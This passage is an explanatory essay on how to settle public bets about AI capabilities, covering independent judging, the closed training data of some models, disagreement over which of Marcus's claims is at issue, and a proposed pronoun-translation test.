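| Cogitate | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for the predictions tested | Two failed predictions, no verdict |

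A fixed prediction and an agreed measure prevent people from reinterpreting a result, but someone still has to apply the measure. Alexander thought he had won in 2022 until graders with no stake in the bet changed his mind. Litt judged his own bet and ruled against himself before he had to, a result that depended on his character as much as on the bet's terms.

Access to training data matters most when people disagree about how a model succeeded. Marcus suspects that GPT-4o's developers trained it on pictures like those in the bet, but outsiders can't check because OpenAI has not published the training data. Researchers can search the training text of an open model such as OLMo, but the strongest models are closed. A new proof largely avoids the problem, since readers can check it without knowing about the system that wrote it.

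The hardest part of settling the dispute is agreeing on which claim is at issue. In a discussion on Astral Codex Ten, a commenter who appears to be Marcus asks which of his claims is supposed to have failed. He writes that his main claim in 2022 was that more training data alone would not stop models from making false statements and reasoning badly. Another commenter responds by citing a different claim, that GPT-2 made mistakes because it had no clear sense of what concepts mean, and points out that newer models get all the examples GPT-2 got wrong right. Both commenters could be correct, since they are discussing different claims.

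Bender's example about the police and the protestors could be the basis for a better test. She and an opponent could commission several hundred new pairs of sentences in which changing one verb, such as "feared" to "advocated", changes who "they" refers to. A translation model that ignored the verb would get exactly half of the sentences right. The two sides could choose a model with published training data and agree on a failing score. They would also have to agree beforehand on what a high score would mean, since Bender could either take it as evidence that the model understands the sentences or decide that translating them never required understanding.
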